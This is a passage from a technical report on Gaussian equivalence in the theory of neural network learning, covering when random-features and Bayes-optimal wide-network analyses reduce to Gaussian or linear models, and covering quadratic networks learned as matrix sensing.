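| Gaussian equivalence, ridge regression | Random features, n, d and p in proportion | Proved | Random matrix theory |
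| Gaussian equivalence, other convex losses | Smooth odd activation, Gaussian feature directions, λ > 0 | Proved | Lindeberg swap |
| Gaussian equivalence, non-convex losses | Smooth mean-zero activation, small individual weights | Partly proved: test error needs further conditions | Continuous interpolation |
| Gaussian equivalence, logistic loss | Sign features or orthogonal feature matrices | Conjectured, with supporting simulations | Replica method |
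| Error formula for non-Gaussian features | Convex loss with bounded slope, Poincaré inequality | Proved | Interpolation to a one-sample problem |
| Weak-to-strong error | ReLU features, training stopped early | Partly proved: assumes Gaussian universality | Random matrix theory |
| Gaussian equivalence for general feature maps | Realistic data, deterministic or trained features | Conjectured, with known exceptions | Simulations |

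## Where does Gaussian equivalence fail, and what replaces it?

Gaussian equivalence relies on the student's output being a sum of many small terms, so it can fail when one non-Gaussian quantity makes up a fixed share of the output. The earlier example, in which the student put all its weight on one feature, was artificial, but the failures below arise in ordinary training.

### More samples and features

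Wen and colleagues studied random features networks in which n and p both grow like d². The inputs are still independent Gaussians and the first layer is random and fixed, but the student now has enough data and features to learn quadratic functions of the input, which it can't do in the proportional limit.

They compared two targets. The first depends on a single direction. With ρ = 1 and ν = w*·x/√d, it is

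y = 1 + √2(ν² − 1) + (ν³ − 3ν)/√6.

The second is a random polynomial. It also has mean 1, a quadratic part with variance 4 and a cubic part with variance 1, but its random coefficients spread that variance over all the quadratic and cubic functions of x. A Gaussian model with matching means and covariances gives the same prediction for both.

The experiment used ReLU features with d = 50, n = 0.5d² = 1,250 and λ = 0.001. The students were trained with either squared loss or hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yω), and test error was either the squared error or the rate of wrong signs. For the random polynomial, the Gaussian prediction matched the simulations in all four combinations of training and test loss. For the target with one direction, it matched only when both losses were squared.

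The number of features matters because each feature has a small component along ν² − 1, just as each had a small component along x₁x₂ in the earlier example. For feature j, this component is (c₂/2)r_j²(ν² − 1), where r_j is the correlation between the pre-activation u_j and ν. With suitable output weights of order one, the components add up to about c₂√p/d times the unit-variance variable (ν² − 1)/√2. For ReLU, this coefficient is 0.018 at d = 1,000 and p = 2,000, but 0.28 at p = d²/2 for any d.

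In the proportional limit, Gaussian equivalence still holds for a nonlinear target. The features depend on ν only linearly, apart from the noise, so one can treat ν as Gaussian and compute the label from it. When p is proportional to d², the features depend on both ν and ν², which can't be jointly Gaussian.

### The chi-squared term

Wen and colleagues explain the failure with a simpler student, whose features are the products x_i x_j and the centred squares of the inputs, d(d+1)/2 in all. Its output is

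ω = (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2,

where the symmetric matrix B holds the trained weights. The target has the same form with a matrix B* whose squared entries add up to 1. After ridge regression on noiseless labels, B is a·B* plus an error matrix whose eigenvalues all tend to zero. The error therefore adds a sum of many small terms to the output, which is close to b·G₂ for a standard Gaussian G₂.

The signal part depends on the eigenvalues of B*. If they are all small, the target is itself close to a Gaussian G₁, and the student's output is close to aG₁ + bG₂, as the Gaussian model predicts. If the target depends on one direction, B* has a single non-zero eigenvalue. The target is then (ν² − 1)/√2, and with G₁ = ν the output is

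ω ≈ a(G₁² − 1)/√2 + bG₂.

The first term is a centred chi-squared variable. It has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard Gaussian, but it never falls below −0.71 and has a long right tail.

For example, when a = 1 and b = 0.5, the squared error is b² = 0.25 under both the true distribution and the Gaussian one. But the Gaussian model predicts that the student gets the sign of the target wrong arccos(1/√1.25)/π = 14.8% of the time, and the true rate is 16.8%. The Gaussian model also implies that half the targets are positive, but only 32% are.

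Here the Gaussian model has the right a and b, because ridge regression depends on the features and targets only through their second moments. Hinge loss also depends on the shape of the distribution, so the Gaussian model can get the trained weights wrong too, and its prediction can then fail even for squared test error.

Wen and colleagues use a theorem about polynomials of Gaussian variables to decide for which targets Gaussian equivalence holds. If a polynomial has variance 1 and contains only Hermite terms of one fixed degree, it approaches a Gaussian as d grows exactly when its fourth moment approaches 3, the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian. For the quadratic target above, the fourth moment is 3 + 12Σλ_i⁴, where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of B*. If the target depends on a single direction, this equals 15 at every d. If the coefficients are random, it is about 3 + 24/d, or roughly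 3.5 at d = 50.

Aguirre-López and colleagues had no such trouble because their teacher has random coefficients, which puts it in the safe class. Their replica calculation assumes that the outputs of the teacher and the student are jointly Gaussian, even when n is proportional to d² or d³. They did not prove this assumption, but their formula matched the rate of wrong signs in simulations at d = 30.

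### The conditional Gaussian model

Wen and colleagues repair the prediction by keeping ν as it is and making everything else Gaussian. For a target that depends on ν alone, the replacement features are

φ_j = κ₀ + κ₁r_jν + (c₂/2)r_j²(ν² − 1) + Gaussian part.

The Gaussian part is independent of ν. It is the sum of a component with the covariance of the remaining linear and quadratic terms and independent noise that stands for all terms of degree three and higher. The model needs only one non-Gaussian term when the target depends on one direction. If the target depends on two directions ν₁ and ν₂, it needs three: ν₁² − 1, ν₂² − 1 and ν₁ν₂. For the random polynomial it needs none, and the model reduces to the ordinary Gaussian one.

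We can still solve this model. Once we fix the values of ν on the training inputs, the rest of each feature vector is Gaussian, so Gordon's comparison applies and gives equations in a few scalars.

Wen and colleagues prove that the real features and the conditional Gaussian ones give the same minimum training loss in the limit. The proof swaps samples one at a time, as Hu and Lu did, but in two rounds. The first makes the terms of degree three and higher Gaussian, and the second does the same for the quadratic terms. They also prove that the test errors agree if the test loss is smooth and the training loss has enough curvature, as a slightly modified logistic loss does.

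The theorems need several other conditions:

- The training loss is convex and smooth, and λ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/log d.
- The activation is a polynomial whose κ₁ shrinks slowly as d grows.
- In classification, the labels contain some noise.

The ReLU experiment at d = 50 does not meet these conditions, but the conditional model matches its results. Wen and colleagues describe the condition on κ₁ as technical and expect that activations with fast-decaying Hermite coefficients would also work.

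The ordinary Gaussian model also mispredicts the separability threshold, the number of features the student needs to classify every training example correctly. Wen and colleagues studied this threshold with d = 50, n = 1,125 and noisy labels that depend on ν. With purely random labels, the threshold is half the number of samples, as in Cover's result. When the labels carried a signal, only the conditional model predicted the threshold closely.

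If n and p grow faster than d², the features also contain higher powers of ν, so the replacement has to keep more non-Gaussian terms. Wen and colleagues leave that construction to a follow-up paper.

### Features after one gradient step

Equivalence can also fail in the proportional limit if the first layer is trained. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple case. All output weights start equal, and the labels come from a noiseless single-layer teacher. The network takes one gradient step on its first layer using n₀ samples, then fits its output weights by ridge regression on separate samples.

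Whether Gaussian equivalence holds depends on the size of the step. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) showed in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that it still holds after a small step. The updated features then do better than random ones, but they cannot outperform the best linear function of the input. A step of order d, in the normalisation of Cui and colleagues, changes the weights by an amount comparable to their initial size, so the equivalence fails.

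Gaussian equivalence fails after the gradient step because the step moves every neuron's weights in nearly the same direction v, which is close to a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i. This changes neuron j's pre-activation from u_j to approximately u_j + r·s, where s is the projection of the input on v, scaled to have variance 1, and r is the strength of the shift. All p neurons receive the same shift r·s, so averaging over them does not remove it.

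The correlation between v and the teacher's weights is

γ = κ₁*/√(κ₁*² + E[y²]/α₀),

where κ₁* is the linear coefficient of the teacher's activation and α₀ = n₀/d. The term E[y²]/α₀ is noise from the finite sample. For a tanh teacher and α₀ = 2.5, γ is 0.84. If the teacher's output is |ν|, κ₁* is zero, so v has no correlation with the teacher.

For an input with a given s, the features behave like ordinary random features with the shifted activation σ(z + rs). Their constants κ₀, κ₁ and κ⋆ therefore depend on s, whereas ordinary Gaussian equivalence would use the same constants for every input. For erf features with r = 1, ignoring a small change in the spread of the random weights, κ₀ rises from 0 at s = 0 to 0.59 at s = 1, while κ₁ falls from 0.65 to 0.47.

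Because κ₀ now varies with s, the network can fit a nonlinear function of s, but still only linear functions in the other directions. Cui and colleagues demonstrated this with d = p = 2,000 and tanh for both teacher and student. Without the first step, the network learned a straight-line approximation to the teacher. With 2.5d samples in the first step, it followed the tanh curve closely.

Their formula for the test error comes from the replica method and approximates the rest of the weight update as unstructured random noise. It closely matched their simulations for all the usual activation functions they tried. The conditional equivalence adapts a theorem by Dandi and co-authors, who also proved that one step of this size learns only a single direction, even when the target depends on several.

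Using ridge regression does less to preserve Gaussian equivalence here than in the quadratic example. When |s| is large, most erf neurons are near ±1 and their outputs vary less, so the random part of the feature vector is shorter for these inputs than for others. Even squared loss is sensitive to these differences in length.

### Inputs of unequal length

Suppose each input is x = a·g, where g has independent standard Gaussian entries and a is a random scale that differs between inputs. If a has a broad distribution, the inputs are heavy-tailed. All coordinates of one input share the same a, so summing over coordinates does not average it out.

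Least squares makes the effect easy to calculate. Let a² be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. Its average is 1, so the covariance is the same as for standard Gaussian inputs. In the earlier ridge calculation, training on an example shrank its residual by the factor 1 + V, and here the factor becomes 1 + a²V. For least squares the equation for V is

E[a²V/(1 + a²V)] = 1/α.

At α = 2 the solution is V = 1/√(0.2 × 1.8) = 1.67, so the excess error is ΔV = 1.67Δ, while the Gaussian prediction for the same covariance is Δ. The error is higher because the short inputs have as much label noise as the long ones but less signal.

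Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, recall that El Karoui found the same pattern for ridge regression in general, where the error depends on the distribution of a but not on the distribution of the entries of g. The remedy is again to condition on the scale a, because it does not average out.

### Classes and factors

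In classification, inputs often come from distinct groups, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. The usual replacement is a Gaussian mixture, with one Gaussian per class that matches the class's mean and covariance. Mai and Liao studied when this mixture is good enough, using a linear classifier trained on inputs built from d independent factors. A few informative factors have opposite means in the two classes, and the rest are noise.

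The errors provably stay the same if the noise factors have any symmetric distribution with a bounded fourth moment, since each contributes little to the output. If the informative factors are not Gaussian within each class, the errors differ from those of the Gaussian mixture, because the classifier puts a weight of order one on each informative factor.

For example, suppose there is one informative factor and the trained classifier's output in the positive class is √2 + e + 0.3G. Here e is the noise in the factor, with variance 1, and G is an independent standard Gaussian. If e is Gaussian, the classifier gets 8.8% of inputs wrong. If e is ±1 with equal probability, the output centres on 2.41 or 0.41 and the classifier gets 4.2% wrong.

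Squared loss is unusual in this model because the trained classifier has the same distribution, in the limit, as one trained on the Gaussian mixture. The classifier therefore can't use the shape of the factors, though its test error still depends on that shape. Mai and Liao compared squared loss with logistic loss for n = 800 and d = 200. Logistic loss did no better with Gaussian factors, but it had higher accuracy when one informative factor had ±1 noise, even with the best penalty for squared loss.

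Replacing a whole mixture with one Gaussian requires stronger assumptions. According to Mai and Liao, earlier work justified it for the training loss when labels are assigned by coin flip, and for both the training and test errors when the clusters share one covariance and the teacher's weights are uncorrelated with the cluster centres. Wen and colleagues note that the replacement fails in general if the covariances differ or the weights are correlated with the centres.

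### A criterion for the student's output

The ±1 factor is a special case of a more general rule. The output on a fresh input x is approximately μ·x plus independent Gaussian noise, where μ is the average trained weight vector. Yaakoubi and colleagues conclude that the output is Gaussian exactly when μ·x is.

The derivation relies on an unproved extension of Gordon's comparison and assumes that the trained weights behave like a Gaussian vector. Under that assumption, variation between training sets adds only Gaussian noise, so any non-Gaussian part of the output must come from μ·x.

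If the input is a structured part plus independent Gaussian noise, only the structured part can make the output non-Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues also apply their formula to conditional Gaussian models, where the input is Gaussian once a few variables s are known. The mean and variance of the output can then both depend on s, and either dependence is enough to make the output non-Gaussian. They leave a systematic study of this case to future work.

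The Gaussian prediction of the error can still be correct when the output is not Gaussian, as the earlier ridge regression test with two-peaked features showed. Yaakoubi and colleagues then replaced the squared loss with a weighted average of squared and absolute loss, and the prediction failed whenever the absolute loss had any weight.

### Tests on real images

Loureiro and colleagues tested the Gaussian covariate model on two real datasets, MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which each contain 70,000 small images. They computed the covariance of the student's features, which the model takes as input, over all 70,000 images in a dataset. They then used the model's formulas to predict the error of a student trained on a smaller subset.

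The model also needs a teacher, which real datasets don't specify. Among linear teachers that fit every label exactly, the choice provably does not matter. The equations then depend on the teacher only through the average of y² and the average of y times the features, which can both be computed from the data.

For ridge regression, a Gaussian formula with measured covariances predicted the squared error very accurately. When the task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, the predictions matched the measured error for raw pixels, random erf features, a kernel, and a scattering transform (a fixed set of image filters), and they captured the double descent peak. The match was also close on Fashion-MNIST with features from a three-layer ReLU network at several stages of training. So the formula can work for trained features too, at least for ridge regression.

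Even there, the measured error stayed above zero as n approached the full 70,000, while the prediction fell towards zero. The assumed teacher fits every image exactly, so in theory a student with enough data recovers it and makes no errors.

The theory did not match the experiments for other losses. On Fashion-MNIST, it predicted the squared error well but gave the wrong classification error. Logistic regression trained to separate animals from other objects in greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs also deviated from the prediction. At n = 2d = 2,048, the student's outputs were visibly non-Gaussian, particularly in the tails.

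The same theory did predict the results of logistic regression on images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-10. But a teacher network labelled those images, whereas the photographs had their real labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the images or the labels caused the theory's failure on the photographs. Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether a different teacher would reproduce the curves for real photographs.

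Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a classifier on two classes of MNIST and found that a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the classifier's outputs did not predict its test performance. Their own formula uses the actual distribution of μ·x, so it needs more than the covariances of the data.

In these tests, the theory explains learning curves more than it forecasts them, because the covariances were measured on the whole data set, including images that the student never trained on. Someone with only n labelled examples could not make the prediction as accurately.

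### When to expect the equivalence to hold

For squared loss and squared test error, the requirements are weak. Gaussian equivalence should give the right error if

- the covariances are correct, whether from a formula or from measurement, and
- the feature vectors have nearly equal lengths, in the sense that quantities such as ‖φ‖²/p barely vary between inputs.

The outputs need not be Gaussian. The second condition excludes heavy-tailed inputs with a random scale and, in principle, features after one large gradient step.

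For any other training or test loss, including the rate of wrong signs after ridge regression, the student's output also has to be jointly Gaussian with the variable that determines the label. For random features with Gaussian inputs, this is a reasonable expectation if

- the first layer is random, or has changed only by small steps,
- n and p are proportional to d, or they are proportional to d² and the target is spread over many directions, and
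- no single output weight is large enough to dominate the sum.

When the inputs come from several classes, each class needs its own Gaussian, and the few factors that separate the classes must be Gaussian within each class.

A histogram of the student's outputs on fresh inputs, one per class if there are classes, is a simple check of Gaussian equivalence. If it is clearly not Gaussian and either the training or the test loss is not squared, the Gaussian prediction is unreliable. A histogram that looks Gaussian is weaker evidence that the prediction is reliable, because the output and the label variable may still not be jointly Gaussian.

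## What changes when all layers are trained on n proportional to d?

When the teacher is a wide network with random weights and n is proportional to d, Gaussian equivalence holds with all layers trained, and even the best possible student learns only a linear function. In the earlier example, where one large gradient step on the first layer broke the equivalence, the teacher depended on a single direction of the input.

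The teacher is the two-layer network F(x) introduced at the start of this report, with k proportional to d and independent standard Gaussian weights in both layers. The labels are F(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ. The Bayesian student is given the activation σ, the weight distribution and Δ, and computes the posterior over all k(d + 1) weights. The activation is odd, so κ₀ = 0.

### A linear teacher with extra noise

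In 2023, Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová conjectured in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* that this student has the same error as one learning from a linear teacher. Their replica calculation requires the joint distribution of the outputs that several networks drawn from the posterior give on a fresh input.

The Nishimori identity implies that the distribution of a single network's weights, averaged over data sets, is the same as the teacher's, with independent Gaussian weights. The network's output is therefore close to Gaussian, as in a random features network.

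For two networks, the answer depends on how similar their hidden neurons are. By the same identity, one of these networks can be the teacher. Cui and colleagues conjecture that no specialisation occurs, meaning that every student neuron has a correlation of only about 1/√d with every teacher neuron, as unrelated random vectors do. They argue that specialisation in committee machines needs α of order k, whereas here α stays fixed while k grows.

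The student can still learn the linear part of the teacher, κ₁θ*·x/√d, where θ* = (1/√k) Σ_j v_j w_j is a single vector with d entries. The corresponding vector θ, computed from the student's weights, can overlap strongly with θ* even though no student neuron is noticeably aligned with any teacher neuron, because the k² tiny alignments add up. The correlation between the nonlinear parts of the two outputs depends on the third and higher powers of these alignments, which are too small to matter even when summed.

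The equivalent teacher is therefore

y = κ₁ θ*·x/√d + κ⋆ξ + label noise,

with a fresh standard Gaussian ξ for every sample. This is a single-layer teacher with ρ = κ₁² and noise variance κ⋆² + Δ. As with random features, κ⋆ξ replaces a deterministic remainder.

The Bayes-optimal student for this teacher is again ridge regression with penalty noise/ρ, for which the earlier formula simplifies to

The test error is E = (κ⋆² + Δ)(1 + V), where λV² + (α + λ − 1)V − 1 = 0 and λ = (κ⋆² + Δ)/κ₁².

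For σ = erf and Δ = 0, κ₁² = 0.424 and κ⋆² = 0.040, so λ = 0.095. At α = 2 this gives V = 0.851 and E = 0.074, compared with E = 0.465 for a student that always outputs zero. As α grows, the error levels off at 0.040. If the labels are the signs of F(x), the student still misclassifies 9.5% of fresh inputs in this limit. None of these formulas depend on the width k.

### More hidden layers

Cui and colleagues extend the conjecture to any fixed number of hidden layers by replacing each layer in turn with a linear one plus noise. The constants κ₁ and κ⋆ differ between layers because the pre-activations shrink or grow on the way through. Let τ be their variance, S the part of it that is linear in x, and N the rest. Starting from τ = S = 1 and N = 0, each layer with unit-variance weights applies

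κ₁ = E σ′(√τ z), κ⋆² = E σ(√τ z)² − κ₁²τ,

S → κ₁²S, N → κ₁²N + κ⋆², τ → S + N.

After the last layer, S is the signal strength ρ of the equivalent teacher, and N + Δ is its noise variance.

For erf, the inputs to a second layer have variance τ = 0.465, which gives κ₁² = 0.660 and κ⋆² = 0.013. The second layer reduces the signal from 0.424 to 0.280, while the noise stays near 0.040. The table gives the Bayes-optimal error without label noise, as a share of the target's variance.

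| Hidden layers | Best ridge penalty N/S | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | Large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 33% | 16% | 11% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 0.142 | 40% | 22% | 15% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 0.173 | 44% | 26% | 18% | 14.8% |

Deeper targets are harder because each layer turns more of the output into something no linear function can capture.

### Ridge regression is enough

If the best student only learns a linear function, simpler methods should match it. Cui and colleagues found that ridge regression on the raw inputs, with penalty N/S, reaches the Bayes-optimal squared error exactly. They also used gradient descent to train all layers of a network about twice as wide as the teacher, and its error was no lower.

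Kernel regression is also optimal if its built-in and explicit penalties add up to the right value, which can require a negative λ. For a teacher with activation tanh(2x), the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.19, but a kernel made from sign features has a built-in penalty of 0.571, so the best λ is 0.637 × (0.19 − 0.571) ≈ −0.24. The kernel formula still works at this value because the eigenvalues of K are at least about 0.363. In simulations, the error matched the Bayes-optimal curve. Random features with a finite width do worse, even with the best penalty.

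For classification, the match with the Bayes-optimal error rate is close but not exact. With two hidden layers of 700 neurons and d = 500, the error rate was about 0.0001 above the Bayes-optimal rate for logistic regression and about 0.001 above it for least squares on the ±1 labels.

These results don't follow from the conjecture about the Bayesian student alone. The network and the linear teacher label the same inputs differently, so a linear student trained on the network's labels need not reach the Bayes-optimal error, even if that error is the same for both teachers. Cui and colleagues apply the formulas for the linear teacher, check them by simulation, and cite parallel work that derives them in some settings.

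### The proof

Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, gave the first proof, for one hidden layer. They interpolate between the two teachers. At stage t, the label depends on

√(1−t) × network output + √t × (κ₁θ·x/√d + κ⋆ξ),

where θ is a new Gaussian vector, and the student knows this rule but not the weights. If the free entropy barely changes between t = 0 and t = 1, the two problems are equally informative, and their Bayes-optimal errors agree in the limit.

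The Nishimori identity removes one part of the derivative in t. For each pair of training inputs, the remaining part compares the correlation between the network's two outputs under random weights with the same correlation for the linear teacher. The mismatch for one pair is of order 1/√k. There are about n² pairs, and their contributions largely cancel, so the total is about n/√k. The proof multiplies this total by the random fluctuation of the free entropy, which is about 1/√n when n and d are proportional. The product is about √(n/k), which vanishes only if k is much larger than n.

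The 2023 theorem therefore left open the case Cui and colleagues had conjectured, where n, d and k are all proportional. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues proved it in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025). They showed that the leading parts of the mismatch cancel, which shrinks it by another factor of about 1/√d because different inputs are nearly orthogonal. They also proved that the outputs of each hidden layer stay nearly orthogonal, so the argument can remove the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the last.

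If d_m is the smallest of the input dimension and the widths, each removal changes the information that the data carry about the weights, per sample, by at most a constant times

(1 + √(n/d_m) + n/d_m)/√d_m.

The theorem's bound vanishes when n, d and all widths grow in proportion, and also when n grows faster than d, as long as n is much smaller than d_m^(3/2). The activation must be odd with bounded first and second derivatives, which allows tanh and erf but not ReLU or sign. The readout function must meet the same condition, which excludes labels that are exact signs. Together with the proof by Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues for single-layer teachers, the theorem establishes the conjectured error for noisy regression.

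### Why d samples are too few

We can see why by counting bits. Let d = k = 1,000 and n = 3,000, with an erf teacher and label noise of variance 0.01. Each label carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 0.465/0.01) ≈ 2.8 bits about the weights, so the training set carries at most 8,400 bits. Estimating one neuron's 1,000 weights to a correlation of 0.5 with their true values takes (1,000/2) log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 208 bits. The data therefore contain enough information to estimate at most about 40 of the 1,000 neurons this accurately.

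The number of neurons that the student could learn stays at 40 if d, k and n all double, so the share it could learn shrinks to zero as they keep growing. The linear part requires much less information to learn, since estimating θ* with a correlation of 0.9 takes about 1,200 bits.

The same count explains why the result fails for a committee machine with two hidden neurons, where there is enough data to learn both neurons' weights. For wide networks, Camilli and colleagues conclude that a student needs n of order d² to do better than the linear model. Their theorem doesn't cover sample sizes between d^(3/2) and d².

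### Does training change the kernel?

Another line of work studies the same scaling and finds that training changes the kernel. A Bayesian network of infinite width, trained on a fixed number of samples, is equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed kernel K. When n and k are proportional, the kernel that describes the trained network differs from K and depends on the labels.

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, showed this for networks with linear activations and arbitrary training data. They integrated out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and found that each step only multiplies the kernel by a number. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, obtained the same rule for one nonlinear hidden layer.

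A short calculation gives the number for a student that fits its labels exactly. Fix the output weights v and let Q = ‖v‖²/k be their mean square. If we treat the outputs on the training inputs as jointly Gaussian, their covariance is QK. The prior contributes (k/2)(log Q − Q) to the log-probability of Q, and the labels contribute −(n/2) log Q − nR/(2Q), where R = yᵀK⁻¹y/n. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

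Q² + (n/k − 1)Q − (n/k)R = 0,

which is the equation of Pacelli and colleagues. With unit weight variance, it is also Li and Sompolinsky's equation for one hidden layer.

R measures the size of the labels relative to their expected size under the prior. If R = 1, then Q = 1 at every width and the kernel does not change. For n = 2k, Q is 0.62 at R = 0.5 and 1.56 at R = 2. In a very wide network, Q stays at 1 whatever the labels are, because changing Q would require changing too many output weights.

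This is consistent with the reduction to a linear teacher. When a matching teacher generates the labels, their covariance over random teachers is K, so the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is n and R = 1. The same holds with label noise if the student uses the correct noise variance. For Gaussian inputs, El Karoui's approximation also turns kernel regression with K into ridge regression on the inputs, with the optimal penalty above.

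When the labels come from elsewhere, Q differs from 1 but still only rescales K. For a student without label noise, this rescaling leaves the average prediction unchanged and alters only how much individual posterior samples vary around it. With noise, it acts like a change in the ridge penalty. Barbier and colleagues therefore describe these networks as equivalent to optimally regularised kernels.

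The rescaling can affect test error in practice, because a typical posterior sample's error includes that variation. In regression tasks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Pacelli and colleagues found that narrower networks did better when R was below 1 and worse when it was above 1.

The theory is less certain for several nonlinear layers. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) approximate the random fluctuations of each layer's kernel by those of a standard random matrix, which leaves one unknown scale per layer. For erf networks with 200 neurons per layer on MNIST, the predicted test errors agreed very closely with simulations. The predictions deviated from simulations when the depth and the number of samples were both large.

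Baglioni and colleagues also studied networks with a scaled-down output, which forces the hidden layers to change more during training. In their approximation, the resulting gain came mainly from lower variation between posterior samples, and much less from a better average prediction.

Convolutional networks, by contrast, apply the same weights to many patches of an image. Training can rescale the contributions of different patches separately, which changes the shape of the kernel as well as its size. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the reduction to a linear model may therefore result from the fully connected architecture.

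## What changes when there are about as many samples as weights?

When n is proportional to d, a student network trained on the outputs of a wide random network has too few samples to learn more than a linear function. If n instead grows like d², with k/d and α₂ = n/d² held fixed, the number of samples per weight, n/(kd), also stays fixed.

### Quadratic activation: learning a matrix

In 2024, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues, in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved the case where the activation is the square. Their teacher averages the squares of its pre-activations:

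y = (1/k) Σ_j (w_j·x/√d)² = xᵀSx/d, with S = (1/k) Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ.

The labels depend on the kd weights only through the symmetric d × d matrix S, and each label is linear in S. Learning the network is therefore matrix sensing, which means recovering a matrix from linear measurements. Subtracting the label's mean and rescaling gives ỹ = √d(y − 1) ≈ Tr[ZS], where Z = (xxᵀ − I)/√d.

The student cannot recover the teacher's individual neurons, because multiplying the k × d weight matrix by any k × k rotation leaves S unchanged, and Gaussian weights are equally likely before and after the rotation. A student can therefore predict every label correctly even if none of its neurons resembles a teacher neuron.

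The same symmetry reduces the number of samples needed. For k < d, there are kd weights, of which about k²/2 combinations are rotations that don't matter. For k ≥ d, the unknowns are the d(d+1)/2 free entries of S. Maillard and colleagues found that, without label noise, the optimal error reaches zero exactly when n equals this count:

α₂ = k/d − ½(k/d)² for k ≤ d, and α₂ = ½ for k ≥ d.

With d = 200 and k = 100, this gives 15,000 samples for a network with 20,000 weights.

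The error below that point follows from two equations. Let e = ‖S − Ŝ‖²/d be the error of the estimated matrix Ŝ, where ‖·‖² sums the squared entries. The prediction of ỹ then has error variance 2e, plus the variance Δ̃ of any noise on ỹ. For large d, the n labels together are as informative as a single noisy copy of S,

R = S + ξ/√q̂, with q̂ = 4α₂/(Δ̃ + 2e),

where ξ is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d. This has the same form as q̂ = α/(Δ + ρ − q) for a single-layer teacher.

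The second equation gives the smallest error with which S can be estimated from R:

e = (1/q̂)·[1 − (4π²/(3q̂)) ∫ μ(t)³ dt].

Here μ is the eigenvalue density of R. It follows from the known eigenvalue density of S by free convolution, the rule for the eigenvalue density of a sum of two large matrices whose eigenvectors are unrelated.

The equations are easy to solve when k is much larger than d. S is then close to the identity plus a matrix of Gaussian entries, so the best estimate shrinks each entry of R towards its mean, and e = 1/(k/d + q̂). Without noise, q̂ = 2α₂/e, so the error relative to its value at α₂ = 0 is 1 − 2α₂, which falls linearly to zero at α₂ = ½.

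### GAMP-RIE

Maillard and colleagues also gave an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, which combines generalised approximate message passing with a rotationally invariant estimator. It treats S as the unknown weight vector and the matrices Z_i as the inputs. For Gaussian noise on ỹ, the steps mirror those of the earlier algorithm. Start with Ŝ = I, f = 0 and V = 2d/k, and repeat:

1. Estimate the outputs: ω_i = Tr[Z_iŜ] − V f_i, with f_i from the previous step.
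2. Compare them with the labels: f_i = (ỹ_i − ω_i)/(Δ̃ + V).
3. Estimate the matrix: R = Ŝ + (Δ̃ + V)/(2α₂d) · Σ_i f_i Z_i. This is the noisy copy of S, with q̂ = 4α₂/(Δ̃ + V).
4. Denoise the spectrum: keep the eigenvectors of R, replace each eigenvalue t by t − (2/q̂)·h(t), and use the result as the new Ŝ. Then set V = 2e.

Here h(t) is the average of 1/(t − t′) over the other eigenvalues t′ of R. Adding noise to a matrix pushes its eigenvalues apart, and the effect is strongest between close neighbours. Step 4 undoes this effect. It keeps the eigenvectors unchanged because the distribution of S favours no direction, so there is no basis for correcting them.

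If we replace the spectral step with a denoiser that shrinks each entry of R separately, the algorithm becomes ridge regression on the products of pairs of inputs. Without noise, its relative error is 1 − 2α₂ at every width, so it needs α₂ = ½ to reach zero error. The spectral step lets GAMP-RIE exploit the fact that S has only k non-zero eigenvalues. For d = 200 and k = 20, GAMP-RIE needs about 3,800 samples, while ridge regression needs 20,000.

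GAMP-RIE reached the optimal error in all the cases that Maillard and colleagues examined, so the quadratic network shows no sign of a hard phase.

With k = d/2 and no label noise, gradient descent from random starting points had almost exactly twice the optimal error, and averaging the predictions over 64 starting points brought the error down to the optimum. A single draw from the posterior also has twice the optimal squared error, because the draw and the teacher vary around the posterior mean by the same amount. Maillard and colleagues therefore conjecture that gradient descent samples from the posterior here, although the loss is not convex. It does not do so with label noise. In their noisy example, all runs ended at the same function once α₂ exceeded about 0.3, so averaging no longer helped and the error stayed above the optimum.

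### What has been proved for quadratic networks

Maillard and colleagues derived their formula with replicas and sketched a proof that relied on two conjectures. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, completed a proof in three parts.

The first step is to replace the matrices Z_i with symmetric Gaussian matrices. This form of Gaussian equivalence requires Tr[ZS] to be close to Gaussian for every S with bounded eigenvalues. Ordinary Gaussian equivalence fails for a quadratic target that depends on a single direction, and the bound excludes such a target because its S would need an eigenvalue of order √d. The wide teacher satisfies the bound because it spreads its variance over about d directions.

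The problem is then a single-layer teacher with Gaussian inputs, except that its weights are the entries of S, which depend on one another. Xu and colleagues extend adaptive interpolation to this case. Earlier theorems on matrix denoising solve the remaining problem of estimating S from R.

The theorem requires some label noise, and it does not cover widths with k/d → 1, where one inequality is missing. It also applies to rectangular matrices, including a simple model of learning from sequences of tokens.

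### Which parts of a general network can be learned

For other activations, the Hermite expansion shows what d² samples can teach. In terms of the Hermite coefficients c_ℓ, the output of a teacher whose activation has mean zero is

F(x) = c₁ θ*·x/√d + (c₂/2d) Tr[S₂(xxᵀ − I)] + terms of degree three and higher,

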